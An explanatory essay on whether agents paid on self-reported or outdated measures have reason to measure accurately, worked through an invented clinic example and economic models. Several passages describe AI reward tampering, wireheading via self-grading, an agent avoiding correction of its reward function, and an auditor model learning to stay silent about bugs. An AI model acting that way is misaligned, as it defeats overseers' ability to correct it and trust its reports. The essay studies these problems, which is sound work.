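# Whether an agent paid on a self-reported or outdated measure has reason to measure accurately

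## Being paid for a measurement

Payment by results requires somebody to measure the results. Often the agent being paid also takes the measurement, and often an old measurement determines the payment until a newer one replaces it. Clinics, contractors who monitor pollution for a regulator, and AI systems in training can all be in this position. Economists and AI researchers have both asked whether such an agent has any reason to measure accurately, and which payment schemes would give it one.

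An invented clinic has 5,000 children on its list. A health authority pays it £500 a year for every percentage point of its recorded vaccination rate. The rate on file is last year's, 80%, so the clinic will receive £40,000 a year until it files a new figure. To learn the current rate, its staff would have to contact the families of a random sample of children and check their vaccination cards, which would cost £20 a child. English general practices work under a milder version of this arrangement. Under NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026), childhood vaccination rates come from the practices' own records, and payments during the year are based on the previous year's achievement, with a settlement afterwards.

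The example involves three numbers that are easy to confuse. The true quantity is the share of the 5,000 children who are vaccinated as of today. The authority cares about this number, but nobody knows it exactly. A reading is the result of measuring it once. If the true rate is 80%, a survey of 100 children might give 77% or 84%. The report is the figure that the clinic files. An honest clinic files its latest reading, but a dishonest one could keep a careful private count and file something else. Last year's 80% is a stale reading, because it still determines the payment although the true rate may have changed. *The future of routine immunization in the developing world* lists outdated census data and reports fabricated to reach targets among the common faults of real coverage figures.

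### Four incentives

The clinic has an obvious incentive to bias its report upward, where bias is the average gap between the report and the true quantity. Overstating the figure by five points earns it £2,500 a year. Staff can do this without forging records. If they quietly drop families who never answer the telephone, and those families vaccinate less, the measurement itself will be too high.

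The plain scheme rewards bias but gives a clinic that cares only about its expected income no reason to be precise. Precision is how little readings scatter around their average (formally, the inverse of their variance). At a true rate of 80%, a survey of 100 children has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so roughly one survey in twenty misses by more than 8 points. A survey of 400 children halves the standard error but costs £8,000 instead of £2,000. The clinic gets nothing for the extra £6,000, because both surveys come out at 80% on average and the authority pays a flat £500 a point, so the expected payment is £40,000 either way. A clinic with thin reserves might still pay something to avoid an unlucky draw. If there were a bonus for reaching a fixed line, say 90%, a clinic just below the line would do better with a noisy survey, and a clinic just above it with a precise one.

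The incentives are reversed if the authority later runs its own large survey, which the clinic can't influence, and pays the clinic more the closer its report came to the survey's result. The clinic then loses money by padding its report and earns some by taking the bigger sample. Whether it earns enough to cover the £6,000 cost depends on how sharply the payment rises as the report gets closer to the result.

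Suppose instead that an outside firm carries out every survey of 100 children to a fixed protocol and files the result itself. The clinic pays the £2,000 fee and can no longer bias the result, but it still decides when to call the firm in. A new survey pays for itself within a year only if coverage has risen more than four points above the 80% on file. If the staff believe coverage is now 86%, they will commission a survey, because they can expect £3,000 in return for the fee. At 83% the extra income would not cover the fee, and at 75% the clinic would lose the fee and a further £2,500 of income. Clinics therefore leave falls and small rises unrecorded, and the authority overpays every clinic whose coverage has fallen, even though each figure on file was unbiased when the firm measured it.

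The fourth incentive concerns corrections made by others. Suppose the authority offers to check the figure at its own expense. A clinic at 75% with 80% on file has reason to delay or discourage the inspection, even if it has never falsified a number, while a clinic at 86% should welcome it. A clinic at 83% would not pay £2,000 for its own survey, but it gains £1,500 a year if the authority corrects the figure. The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the rules. If the authority's formula double-counts doses given in hospital, a clinic that has reported honestly still gains by not mentioning the error.

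Distinguishing the four problems matters because fixing one can leave another in place. An outside surveyor stops the clinic from padding its figures, but the clinic can still choose when to file. A fixed annual filing date removes that choice but doesn't stop the padding.

### Three questions to ask of a scheme

Much of this can be predicted from who produces the figure, how old it may be, and whether pay depends on the reported value or on its accuracy. The original scheme uses about the worst combination a payer could choose: the clinic produces the figure, the figure may be of any age, and pay depends on the reported value.

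The English scheme handles outdated figures better. Final payment depends on the rate on 31 March, and a settlement corrects any earlier payments, so a practice gains little more from an old, flattering figure than an interest-free advance. On the other two questions, the scheme resembles the invented clinic, since practices enter the records themselves and earn more for higher rates, within upper and lower limits. However, the body that commissions the service may ask to inspect a sample of patient records. An audit like this, which checks figures against independent evidence and has consequences for the agent, makes pay depend partly on accuracy in a scheme that otherwise rewards only the level reported. The strength of that incentive depends on how often audits take place and what happens to agents whose figures are found to be wrong.

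A language model that grades its own work is an extreme case. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained models on tasks such as writing a one-sentence summary of a news article. ("Wireheading" means seizing control of one's own reward.) In one version of the training, the model writes its summary, gives itself a score between 0 and 1, and receives that score as its reward. The agent produces the figure, its pay depends on the level of that figure, and the figure is never outdated because every summary gets a new grade. The model can raise its reward by writing better summaries or by giving itself higher scores. In another version, the model still grades itself in the same way, but its reward comes from an outside measure of quality that ignores the grade, so giving itself higher scores no longer raises its reward.

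### Agents that learn from reward

The summarising model is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and is then adjusted so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term broadly, for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

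Paying such a program is a figure of speech, since the reward only shapes what the program does next. When researchers say that the agent has an incentive, they mean that some course of action would bring in more reward, so a capable enough learner may come to follow it, with or without anything like an intention. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. By this test, the clinic has an instrumental goal to call in the survey firm at 86% but not at 75%.

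The system that computes the reward has parts that correspond closely to those of the clinic's contract. The reward function, usually a piece of software, is like the £500 formula. A channel supplies the function with information about the world, as the report does for the authority. The human user may also be able to update the function, as the authority can correct its own rules.

The intended reward is the reward the designer means to give, and the observed reward is the one the agent receives. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose designer intends to reward it for arriving at a destination. The reward function gets the car's position from a GPS receiver, so the car receives a reward whenever the receiver places it at the destination. The two rewards usually coincide, but the car then finds a bug that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

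Observed reward can differ from intended reward through specification gaming or reward tampering. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the first as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The height was measured correctly, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Reward tampering is influencing the process that computes the reward, or the information fed to it. In a variant of the diamond grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what its camera sees, and the reward function counts them. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering when the agent avoids a user who would have corrected a faulty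 reward function, as the clinic does when it puts off the inspector.

Suppose the clinic's recorded rate covers only first doses. If the clinic focuses on first doses and neglects second doses, it is gaming the specification, though its report may be completely accurate. It would be tampering if it recorded doses it never gave.

Researchers draw the boundary between tampering and specification gaming in slightly different places. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the problems within specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues at first present the two as parallel problems, and later describe falsified input as a special kind of gaming. Africa and Ting make interference with the measurement a subset of "reward hacking", their broader term for exploiting loopholes in a reward. They insist on distinguishing it from ordinary loopholes because the remedies differ. Ordinary loopholes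 call for a better-specified objective, while tampering calls for an arrangement in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Some cases are still hard to classify. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human evaluators thought it had grasped the object. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, in contrast to wireheading, though it is hard to see how it differs from putting a picture on the lens. Tampering matters more to the question of accurate measurement, because an agent can game a specification while leaving every reading correct.

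### Why Goodhart's law does not settle the matter

Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The more familiar wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The maxim seems to imply that the clinic's figure will inevitably become unreliable.

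Goodhart's law covers different processes, however, and some of them involve no misconduct. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The simplest is statistical. If the authority gives a prize to the clinics with the highest reported rates, it will select partly for good clinics and partly for lucky samples, so the winners' true rates will on average be lower than their reported ones. In the second, a relationship that held for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. In the third, the payer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In the fourth, an agent with its own aims breaks that link.

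El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. They find that the kind of effect stays the same as long as extreme values of the gap and the goal are rare enough.

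These results take a gap between measure and goal as given and show what happens under optimisation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise of fixed variance, and nobody can spend money to reduce that variance. The clinic can pay to survey 400 children instead of 100, or it can skip the survey. Whether it would pay for a better measurement depends on its income and costs, and the answer can contradict the maxim. The clinic with a true figure of 86% and 80% on file spends £2,000 to replace the wrong figure with one that is probably more accurate, because the figure is a target worth £500 a point. Without that payment, it would have kept the old figure.

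## The theory of pay that rises with the reported figure

Suppose the clinic receives a bonus proportional to the figure it reports and faces a penalty for missing the truth. A short textbook-style calculation then separates its incentive to pad the figure from its incentive to make the figure precise. The calculation shows why the invented authority could double the bonus and get more padding but no better surveys.

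### A bonus and an audit in one formula

Suppose the clinic believes its true rate has mean μ and variance σ². It reports a rate r and earns a bonus of b for every point reported. Later an audit establishes the true rate, and the authority deducts k/2 times the square of the gap between the reported and true rates, where k is the strength of the audit. Because the gap is squared, a ten-point error costs the clinic four times as much as a five-point error.

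The clinic doesn't know the true rate when it files. On average, the squared gap will be (r − μ)², which comes from reporting something other than its own belief, plus σ², which comes from not knowing the truth. Its expected payment is therefore

b·r − (k/2)·[(r − μ)² + σ²].

Raising the report r earns the clinic b per point and increases the expected deduction at a rate of k(r − μ) per point. The clinic does best where these rates are equal, at r = μ + b/k, so it reports b/k points more than its estimate μ. Its uncertainty about the true figure lowers its expected pay by kσ²/2 whatever it reports, so it would pay at most that amount to learn the figure exactly.

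If b = 1, k = 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 6 points, the clinic pads its report by 4 points and would pay up to 4.5 for certainty. Doubling the bonus raises the padding to 8 points but leaves the value of certainty at 4.5. If the authority instead doubles the strength of the audit, the padding falls to 2 points and the value of certainty rises to 9.

The bonus gives no reason to measure, just as the flat £500 a point gave no reason to pay for a larger survey. The clinic's belief after a survey, averaged over the possible results, equals its belief before, so the clinic gains from measuring only through a smaller deduction.

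That gain may not cover the cost of a survey. Suppose one unit in the formula is the £500 that the authority pays per point. Certainty is then worth £2,250 to the clinic. A survey of 100 children, with a standard error of 4 points, would cut the variance of the clinic's belief from 36 to about 11 (if the belief and the survey error are both normally distributed). That saves about £1,560 in expected deductions but costs £2,000, so the clinic doesn't commission it. At k = 0.5 the saving doubles and the survey is worth buying. The larger survey of 400 children costs £6,000 more, and k would have to reach about 3.2, roughly thirteen times its original value, for the extra saving to cover that.

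All this depends on an audit that compares the report with the truth. Many inspections compare it only with the agent's own records, to find out whether the agent lied. The deduction then depends on (r − μ)² and no longer on σ², so the clinic still pads by b/k but gains nothing from precision. A clinic that has never looked at a vaccination card has no evidence for its report to contradict. Staff who leave out the families who never answer the telephone would also pass, since their records would agree with their report.

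The result can hold even if audits are infrequent or imperfect. If the authority audits one clinic in ten and multiplies the deduction by ten, k is unchanged for a clinic that cares only about its average income. If random error in the audit is unrelated to the clinic's mistakes, it adds a constant to the expected deduction and changes neither the padding nor the value of a survey.

A payer who knows b and k could also subtract the 4 points of padding from every report. The clinic's best choice wouldn't change, because the deduction is the same whatever the clinic reports. In practice, some clinics fear an audit more than others and pad less, so the payer can't tell whether to subtract two points from a report or eight. Such a correction also can't supply the precision that the clinic didn't buy.

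### Bonuses for reaching a line

A fixed bonus for passing a threshold changes the value of precision even without an audit. Suppose the authority pays £10,000 to any clinic that scores at least 50 on a quality measure, and the gauge has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A clinic whose true score is 48 passes about 16% of the time, and one whose true score is 52 passes about 84% of the time. With a perfect gauge, the first would never pass and the second always would. The error therefore raises the first clinic's expected payment by about £1,600 and lowers the second's by the same amount.

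If the clinics could choose the gauge, the one at 48 would choose a less accurate one. An error of 4 points raises its chance of passing to 31% and lowers the other clinic's to 69%. The clinic at 48 would gain more from being allowed to repeat the test and report the best result, since three attempts with the original gauge give it a 40% chance of passing.

The English vaccination scheme creates a milder form of the same incentives because pay does not rise with the vaccination rate below a lower limit or above an upper one. A practice just below the lower limit can gain from an error that overstates its rate, but it loses nothing if an error understates it. For a practice just above the upper limit, errors can only cost money.

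An agent may demand better measurement only because it is just over a threshold, so a payer can't infer from the demand that the scheme as a whole rewards accuracy.

### Tasks that the measure misses

So far, the clinic has chosen only what to report. It also has to decide how to divide its effort between what the authority measures and what it doesn't. The standard treatment of this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In its model, an agent divides effort among several tasks and bears the cost. The payer benefits from the effort but sees only noisy signals of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the signals.

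With a single task, the best bonus equals the value of extra effort to the payer divided by 1 + r·C·σ². Here r is the agent's aversion to risk, C is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If r·C is 0.25, the payer should pass on half the value of each extra unit of effort when the variance is 4, and a tenth when it is 36. A strong bonus costs more when the measure is noisier, because the payer has to compensate the agent for the risk that measurement error adds to its pay.

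Risk aversion qualifies the earlier result when somebody else produces the signal. An agent that dislikes swings in income would then pay up to r·b²·σ²/2 to remove the noise from the measure that determines its pay, and this amount grows with the bonus. An agent that writes its own report can avoid the risk more cheaply by not measuring and filing the same safe figure every year.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers based on test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for scores draws effort away from the untested work, so the payer has to weigh the gain in basic skills against what pupils lose elsewhere. Even a test with no error may therefore be a poor basis for pay. Suppose the test has no error and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of untested teaching. If an hour of either kind is worth 1 to the payer,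 the best bonus is 0.5. If an hour of untested teaching is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than 2, the best bonus is negative.

They prove a stronger result for a builder whose punctuality the homeowner can measure but whose attention to detail she can't. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and the builder finds all effort equally tiring, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all effort into punctuality. The proof assumes that the builder will do a fair amount of work for a flat wage and divide it as the homeowner asks, so the result fails for agents who do nothing without a bonus.

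Careful measurement can be one of the neglected tasks. If the authority pays for a high vaccination rate and can't see how thoroughly the clinic traced its families, the clinic may neglect tracing just as the builder may neglect detail. The model also covers manipulation. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention doctored accounts among the activities that can change a performance measure, and they note in a footnote that bias can replace random error in their theory. If manipulation wastes resources, the payer has to weigh that waste against the real work that a bonus encourages.

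In a simple version of that trade-off, the agent can raise its figure by real improvement or by padding, and the cost of each rises with its square. If padding costs as much as real improvement, the best bonus is half the value of a real point. If padding costs a ninth as much, the best bonus is a tenth of that value. These match the bonuses above for variances of 4 and 36. A payer who knows that the figures are easy to pad should therefore attach little money to them, much as it would if they were very noisy.

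Besides shifting their effort, teachers can cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a 1989 case in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests in order to improve her own performance rating.

Their analysis of job design suggests that a payer who can split the work between two people should give the easily measured tasks to one, with strong bonuses, and the rest to the other, with weak ones. The accuracy of a survey is hard to observe, so by this logic the surveyor should receive a flat fee and should not be the person whose results are being surveyed. As evidence for the wider theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. The perceived difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent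 agents. This correlation fits the theory, but it concerns how firms organise sales and provides little evidence about whether anyone measured more accurately.

George Baker's 1992 model of distorted performance measures leaves out noise and risk. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent's circumstances vary, and the measure rewards effort in the wrong circumstances. For example, in half of all weeks an hour of the clinic's work might add 3 points to its score and 1 unit of real protection, while in the other half, when measles is spreading, it adds 1 point and 3 units. The score and the protection both rise by 2 per hour on average, and the score is recorded correctly. But a clinic paid for its score works hardest in the weeks when measles isn't spreading and its work protects people less.

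If the cost of effort is half its square, the best bonus per point is 0.6 of the value of a unit of protection, which produces a net benefit of 0.9 a week. A bonus equal to the full value would produce only 0.5, while a measure that tracked protection exactly would allow 2.5. Measuring the same score more precisely would not recover any of the loss, so here the payer should spend its money on finding a different measure.

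### Paying to verify

The theories so far take the payer's information as given. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, considers people who could gain by sharing risk, but whose resources are known only to themselves unless someone pays to verify them. He uses this to explain why real contracts, such as plain debt, are often simpler than they might be.

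If two reports that nobody checks lead to different payments, the agent will file whichever one suits it, true or not. Payments must therefore be the same for all unchecked reports. This is the reasoning behind the debt contract, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum however well the business does, and the lender examines the books only when the borrower claims that it can't pay.

The invented clinic's contract violates this condition throughout, because each unchecked report earns a different sum. Under Townsend's principle, the authority would pay a flat £40,000 without checking and verify any claim for more. Some true differences would then go unrewarded, because if a reliable survey costs £8,000, it makes little sense to commission one so that a clinic at 86% can collect another £3,000. The authority would accept an inaccurate figure within some range because correcting it costs too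 much. However, Townsend's theory assumes that agents already know their own resources, so it explains when they will tell the truth but not why anyone would try to find it out.

Self-reporting can also save on verification. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, study an authority that catches harmful acts only some of the time and allows people to report their own. Suppose a factory with a leak has a 10% chance of being caught and fined £50,000, so its expected fine is £5,000. If the authority accepts £5,000 from factories that come forward, reporting costs no more on average than hiding, and the deterrent is as strong as before. Kaplow and Shavell find that this saves the authority the effort of detecting those who report, and that those who report benefit from facing a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

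That calculation assumes that the factory knows about its leak. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 30% chance of one and that a test costs £400. If it stays ignorant, it expects to pay £1,500 in fines. If it tests and reports whatever it finds, it expects to pay £1,900 including the test, so it has no reason to test. Cutting the charge for self-reporters to £3,000 makes testing worthwhile, since the expected total falls to £1,300. But a factory that already knows about its leak would also be charged less, which weakens the deterrent. An authority that wants agents to discover their own faults has to accept weaker deterrence or subsidise the test.

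### When the inspector has a choice

In the opening formula, the strength of the audit, k, is fixed. But inspectors have their own costs and incentives, and may stop inspecting when they expect to find nothing. In the simplest model of this problem, the inspection game, a clinic chooses whether to inflate its figure and an inspector chooses whether to check it, each without knowing the other's choice.

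Let b now be the clinic's whole gain from inflating. If the inspector catches the inflation, the clinic loses b and pays a fine F. An inspection costs the inspector c, and catching an inflated figure is worth a larger amount, g. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If clinics never inflate, the inspector stops checking, so clinics start to inflate every time. The inspector then always checks, and clinics stop inflating.

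In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. If the inspection probability is p, inflating earns a clinic b(1 − p) − Fp on average, which is zero when p = b/(b + F). If a fraction q of clinics inflate, an inspection brings in qg − c on average, which is zero when q = c/g.

Suppose that a clinic gains £2,500 by inflating its figure by five points, the fine is £7,500, an inspection costs £2,000, and catching an inflated figure is worth £10,000 to the inspector. Inspectors then check 25% of clinics, and 20% of clinics inflate. If the authority triples the fine to £22,500, inspections fall to 10%, but 20% of clinics still inflate. If a larger bonus for high figures instead doubles the gain from inflating to £5,000, with the fine at its original level, inspections rise to 40% and the share of clinics that inflate again stays the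 same. To reduce that share, the authority must make inspections cheaper or make catching an inflated figure more valuable to the inspector. Halving the cost of an inspection would reduce the share to 10%.

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result around 1990, and it is now known as the paradox of penalties. It shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in the literature review of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that higher punishment reduces inspection in laboratory games, as the theory predicts, but that offenders also respond to the punishment more than the theory predicts. Fines therefore seem to have some direct effect on people, though part of it is lost because inspectors inspect less.

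Agarwal and colleagues use the same game to study language models in training. One model, the solver, produces an answer, and another, the auditor, decides whether to have it checked. The solver can gain from a persuasive but wrong answer, but loses reward if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns reward for each wrong answer it catches, and loses reward for each audit and each false alarm. When false alarms carry no penalty, the share of wrong answers in equilibrium is the reward the auditor loses per audit divided by the reward it earns per catch, as in the clinic's case. The audit rate is the solver's gain from a wrong answer divided by what it loses when caught.

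Penalising inspectors for false alarms makes inflated figures more common. In the clinic example, a £2,000 penalty for each inspection of an honest clinic would raise the share of inflated figures from 20% to a third, because inspectors would need a higher chance of finding an inflated figure to make an inspection worthwhile.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained such a pair on programming problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model in each role. The solver wrote code or declined to answer. The auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug, or declined. In one run with fixed rewards, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time by the 46th of 80 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor too few bugs to catch.

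Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. At the end of that run, about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong solutions, so the auditor had plenty of errors to find. The reward table also penalized the auditor for false alarms and invalid tests, but not for staying silent about a bug. An auditor that was bad at writing tests could do best by staying silent however often the solver was wrong, so under this explanation too, it had lost its reason to measure.

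In another run, a program kept switching among eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently given better results. Wrong solutions fell from 62% of outputs to 29%, but stayed near 60% in the runs with fixed rewards and in a run without an auditor. Part of the fall came from the solver declining more often. It was fairly good at declining problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems.

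This is weaker evidence for the game than for adaptive training in general. Each method had only one training run, and the eight reward tables ended with almost identical estimated values, so it is hard to say which incentives mattered. The final solver did about as well with auditors from earlier in training as with its own. On a separate coding benchmark, the final solver gave fewer wrong answers than the solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems.

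### Inspectors who commit in advance

The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate before the clinics choose whether to inflate their figures. At the original fine of £7,500, a commitment to check 26% of clinics makes inflating unprofitable for all of them. Higher fines then become useful again because they lower the inspection rate needed. At £22,500, a rate of 11% is enough, and the expected cost of inspection falls from £520 to £220 a clinic.

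The promise to inspect must remain credible once every clinic is honest. At that point each inspection costs £2,000 and catches nobody, so an inspector who can revise the plan will cut it, and clinics that foresee the cut will inflate their figures. Publishing the sampling rate helps if an outside body draws the sample and the budget can't be spent on anything else. The payer can also hire a separate inspector whose reward makes inspecting worthwhile, although the inspector and the clinic may then collude. In AI training, a designer can program a fixed audit rate that continues however rarely the audits find anything. The difficulty in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment arose because the auditor was itself learning from reward.

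They propose a partial form of commitment for such cases. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes. Neither model can predict which answers the judge will see. An error the auditor missed can then reduce both models' reward, so the auditor no longer gains by staying silent. The economist David Rahman suggested a related device in 2012, in which the employer occasionally arranges a violation to test whether the monitor reports it.

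Random review still deters bad answers only if the penalty is large enough. If a perfect judge sees 5% of the answers that the auditor passes, and the auditor flags nothing, a solver that gains the equivalent of £2,500 from each bad answer will be deterred only if it loses more than £50,000 when caught. If the judge is imperfect, the loss must be larger, and review can punish an honest solver more than a dishonest one if the auditor flags good answers more often than bad ones.

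## The theory of outdated readings that the agent can choose to update

Inspections can catch an inflated report, but a score can also be wrong because it is old. Suppose the authority now pays the clinic £500 a year for each point of a quality score, based on the last reading, 50, until the clinic files a newer one. An outside firm will measure the score exactly for £1,000, which equals a year's payment for two points. Nobody can falsify a reading, so any error on file comes from clinics' choices about whether to measure and whether to file the result.

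### Clinics that know their true score

As with the vaccination survey, staff who already know the true score call in the firm only when the higher score would earn back the fee, which here means a score above 52. In a large group of such clinics, all have 50 on file, but their true scores now follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About 42% are above 52 and update. The other 58% keep the 50, although their true scores average about 43. The average score on file rises to 53.9, while the average true score is still 50.

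The gap widens with time. Suppose each clinic's score changes every year by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10. If surveys were free, the figure on file would be the clinic's highest score since it first filed. On average, it would overstate the current score by about 4 points after one year, 7 after two and 11 after four. The overstatement grows more slowly if scores tend to return to a normal level.

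The fee does little to limit this, because the longer a reading lasts, the smaller the rise needed to repay the fee. If a reading counts for four years, a rise of half a point repays the £1,000. An AI system that could influence when its users correct an outdated reward function would have the same reason to welcome some corrections and avoid others.

### Clinics that have to find out

Many clinics will have only a rough idea of their score. Suppose the staff expect 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and have to file whatever the firm finds. Good and bad results balance out, so the expected gain in score is zero and the clinic doesn't measure.

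If the clinic may discard results below 50, it gains from a high result and loses nothing from a low one. The survey then raises its recorded score by about 4 points on average, which is worth £2,000 over a year, so the clinic measures. Half the time it files the result, and the other half it keeps collecting payment for 50, knowing that its true score is lower, by 8 points on average.

More generally, if a clinic expects a score of m with standard deviation s and has r on file, the survey is worth

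(m − r)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), where z = (m − r)/s.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. When m equals r, the value is about 0.4 times s, so greater uncertainty makes a survey more valuable. Errors in the survey also raise its value, because the clinic can file results that err in its favor and discard those that err against it. A survey with a standard error of 10 points would be worth 5.6 points to this clinic, compared with 4 for an exact one, so the right to discard results gives the clinic a reason to measure but also a reason to prefer an inaccurate survey.

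Suppose the staff suspect that the true score is nearer 46. If they must file the result, a survey will lower their score by 4 points on average, which costs them £3,000 including the fee. They will measure only if the result is worth more than that for running the clinic, for example because it shows which families the reminders fail to reach. A clinic that expects 54 gains £1,000 after the fee. If the authority requires clinics to file any survey result but does nothing else, it gets new readings from clinics that expect a higher score and keeps the old readings for those that expect a lower one.

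The table gives the expected gain, in points, from a survey before the two-point fee. In the last two columns, the old reading has expired, and a clinic that files nothing is paid for a default score of 40.

| Score the clinic expects | Must file, 50 on file | May discard, 50 on file | Must file, default of 40 | May discard, default of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | −4 | 2.3 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 4.0 | 10 | 10.8 |
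| 54 | 4 | 6.3 | 14 | 14.4 |

### Readings that expire

Expiry changes the worried clinic's decision. With a default of 40, a survey is worth 6 points to a clinic that expects to score 46, even if it has to file the result. Among clinics that know their true scores, all those above 42 now renew their readings. The remaining 21% let theirs lapse and are paid as if they had scored 40, although their true scores average about 36. Across all clinics, the average overstatement falls from 3.9 points to about 0.8.

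This accuracy costs money because 79% of clinics commission a survey in the first year instead of 42%, and many of them learn that little has changed. Expiry also penalises clinics for accidents. If the survey firm cancels and a clinic at 50 misses the deadline, the clinic loses £5,000. A lower default would lead more of the weakest clinics to commission surveys, but it would make such accidents more expensive, up to £25,000 with a default of zero.

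Clinics that expect a result below 42 still don't measure, and they may be the ones the authority most wants to find. Clinics that are allowed to discard results will also hide any below 40. Combining expiry with compulsory filing prevents clinics from hiding results, since a clinic that expected 46 and found 35 would have to file the 35.

### Treating missing data as bad news

The authority could infer a clinic's score from its failure to file, instead of fixing a default in advance. Suppose all clinics know their scores and can prove them at no cost. If only those above 50 file, the rest average 42, so the authority pays them as if they had scored 42. Clinics between 42 and 50 now do better by filing. The remaining clinics then average 36, so those above 36 file too, and the average of the rest drops to 32. This continues until only the worst clinic is left, and it gains nothing by filing.

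Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but can't misstate it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

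The argument holds only if sellers can't lie, proof costs almost nothing, and buyers know that the seller has the information. When proof is too expensive, Grossman adds, buyers can't tell sellers apart unless sellers can offer a warranty against something both sides can observe later, such as a breakdown.

Milgrom notes that the buyer must be able to verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. He also studies a buyer who can take in only a few observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. If an authority reads only three of a clinic's twelve monthly results and lets the clinic pick them, it should expect to see the best three.

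A payer often can't tell whether a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. In one of his two explanations, the manager may have no information, so investors can't be sure that a silent manager is hiding bad news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller stays silent if the test shows low quality, and buyers can't tell whether it did or was inconclusive.

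Suppose half the clinics have a recent reading, and the authority can't tell which half. If it pays silent clinics what they are worth on average, it will pay them for a score of about 47. About 39% of the clinics that have a reading will have one below that, and they will stay silent. If 90% of clinics have a reading, the score that silent clinics are paid for falls to about 41. In both cases the authority pays the right amount on average, but it overpays clinics that are hiding a bad reading and underpays those that have no reading. A clinic with no reading and an expected score of 50 loses about £1,400 in the first case and £4,500 in the second.

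### Compulsory filing and the decision to test

The unravelling argument assumes that the seller already has the information. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let the seller decide whether to test and reach the paradoxical conclusion that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Polinsky and Shavell describe testing in this model as free.

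In the clinic example, if filing is voluntary, the authority can't tell an untested clinic from one that is withholding a bad result. A sceptical authority pays both very little, so the clinic does better to test and file. If the authority can enforce a duty to file every result, it knows that a clinic that files nothing hasn't tested. It then has no reason to pay that clinic for less than the average of 50, and the clinic has nothing to gain on average from a test.

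When testing costs money, the extra tests under voluntary filing may be wasteful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information. Suppose every clinic expects a score of 50, a survey costs £1,000, and the authority assumes that any clinic that doesn't file is hiding a low score. Each clinic then buys a survey to avoid that assumption. The average score is still 50, so the total paid to the clinics stays the same, and the £1,000 each one spent only changes how that total is divided.

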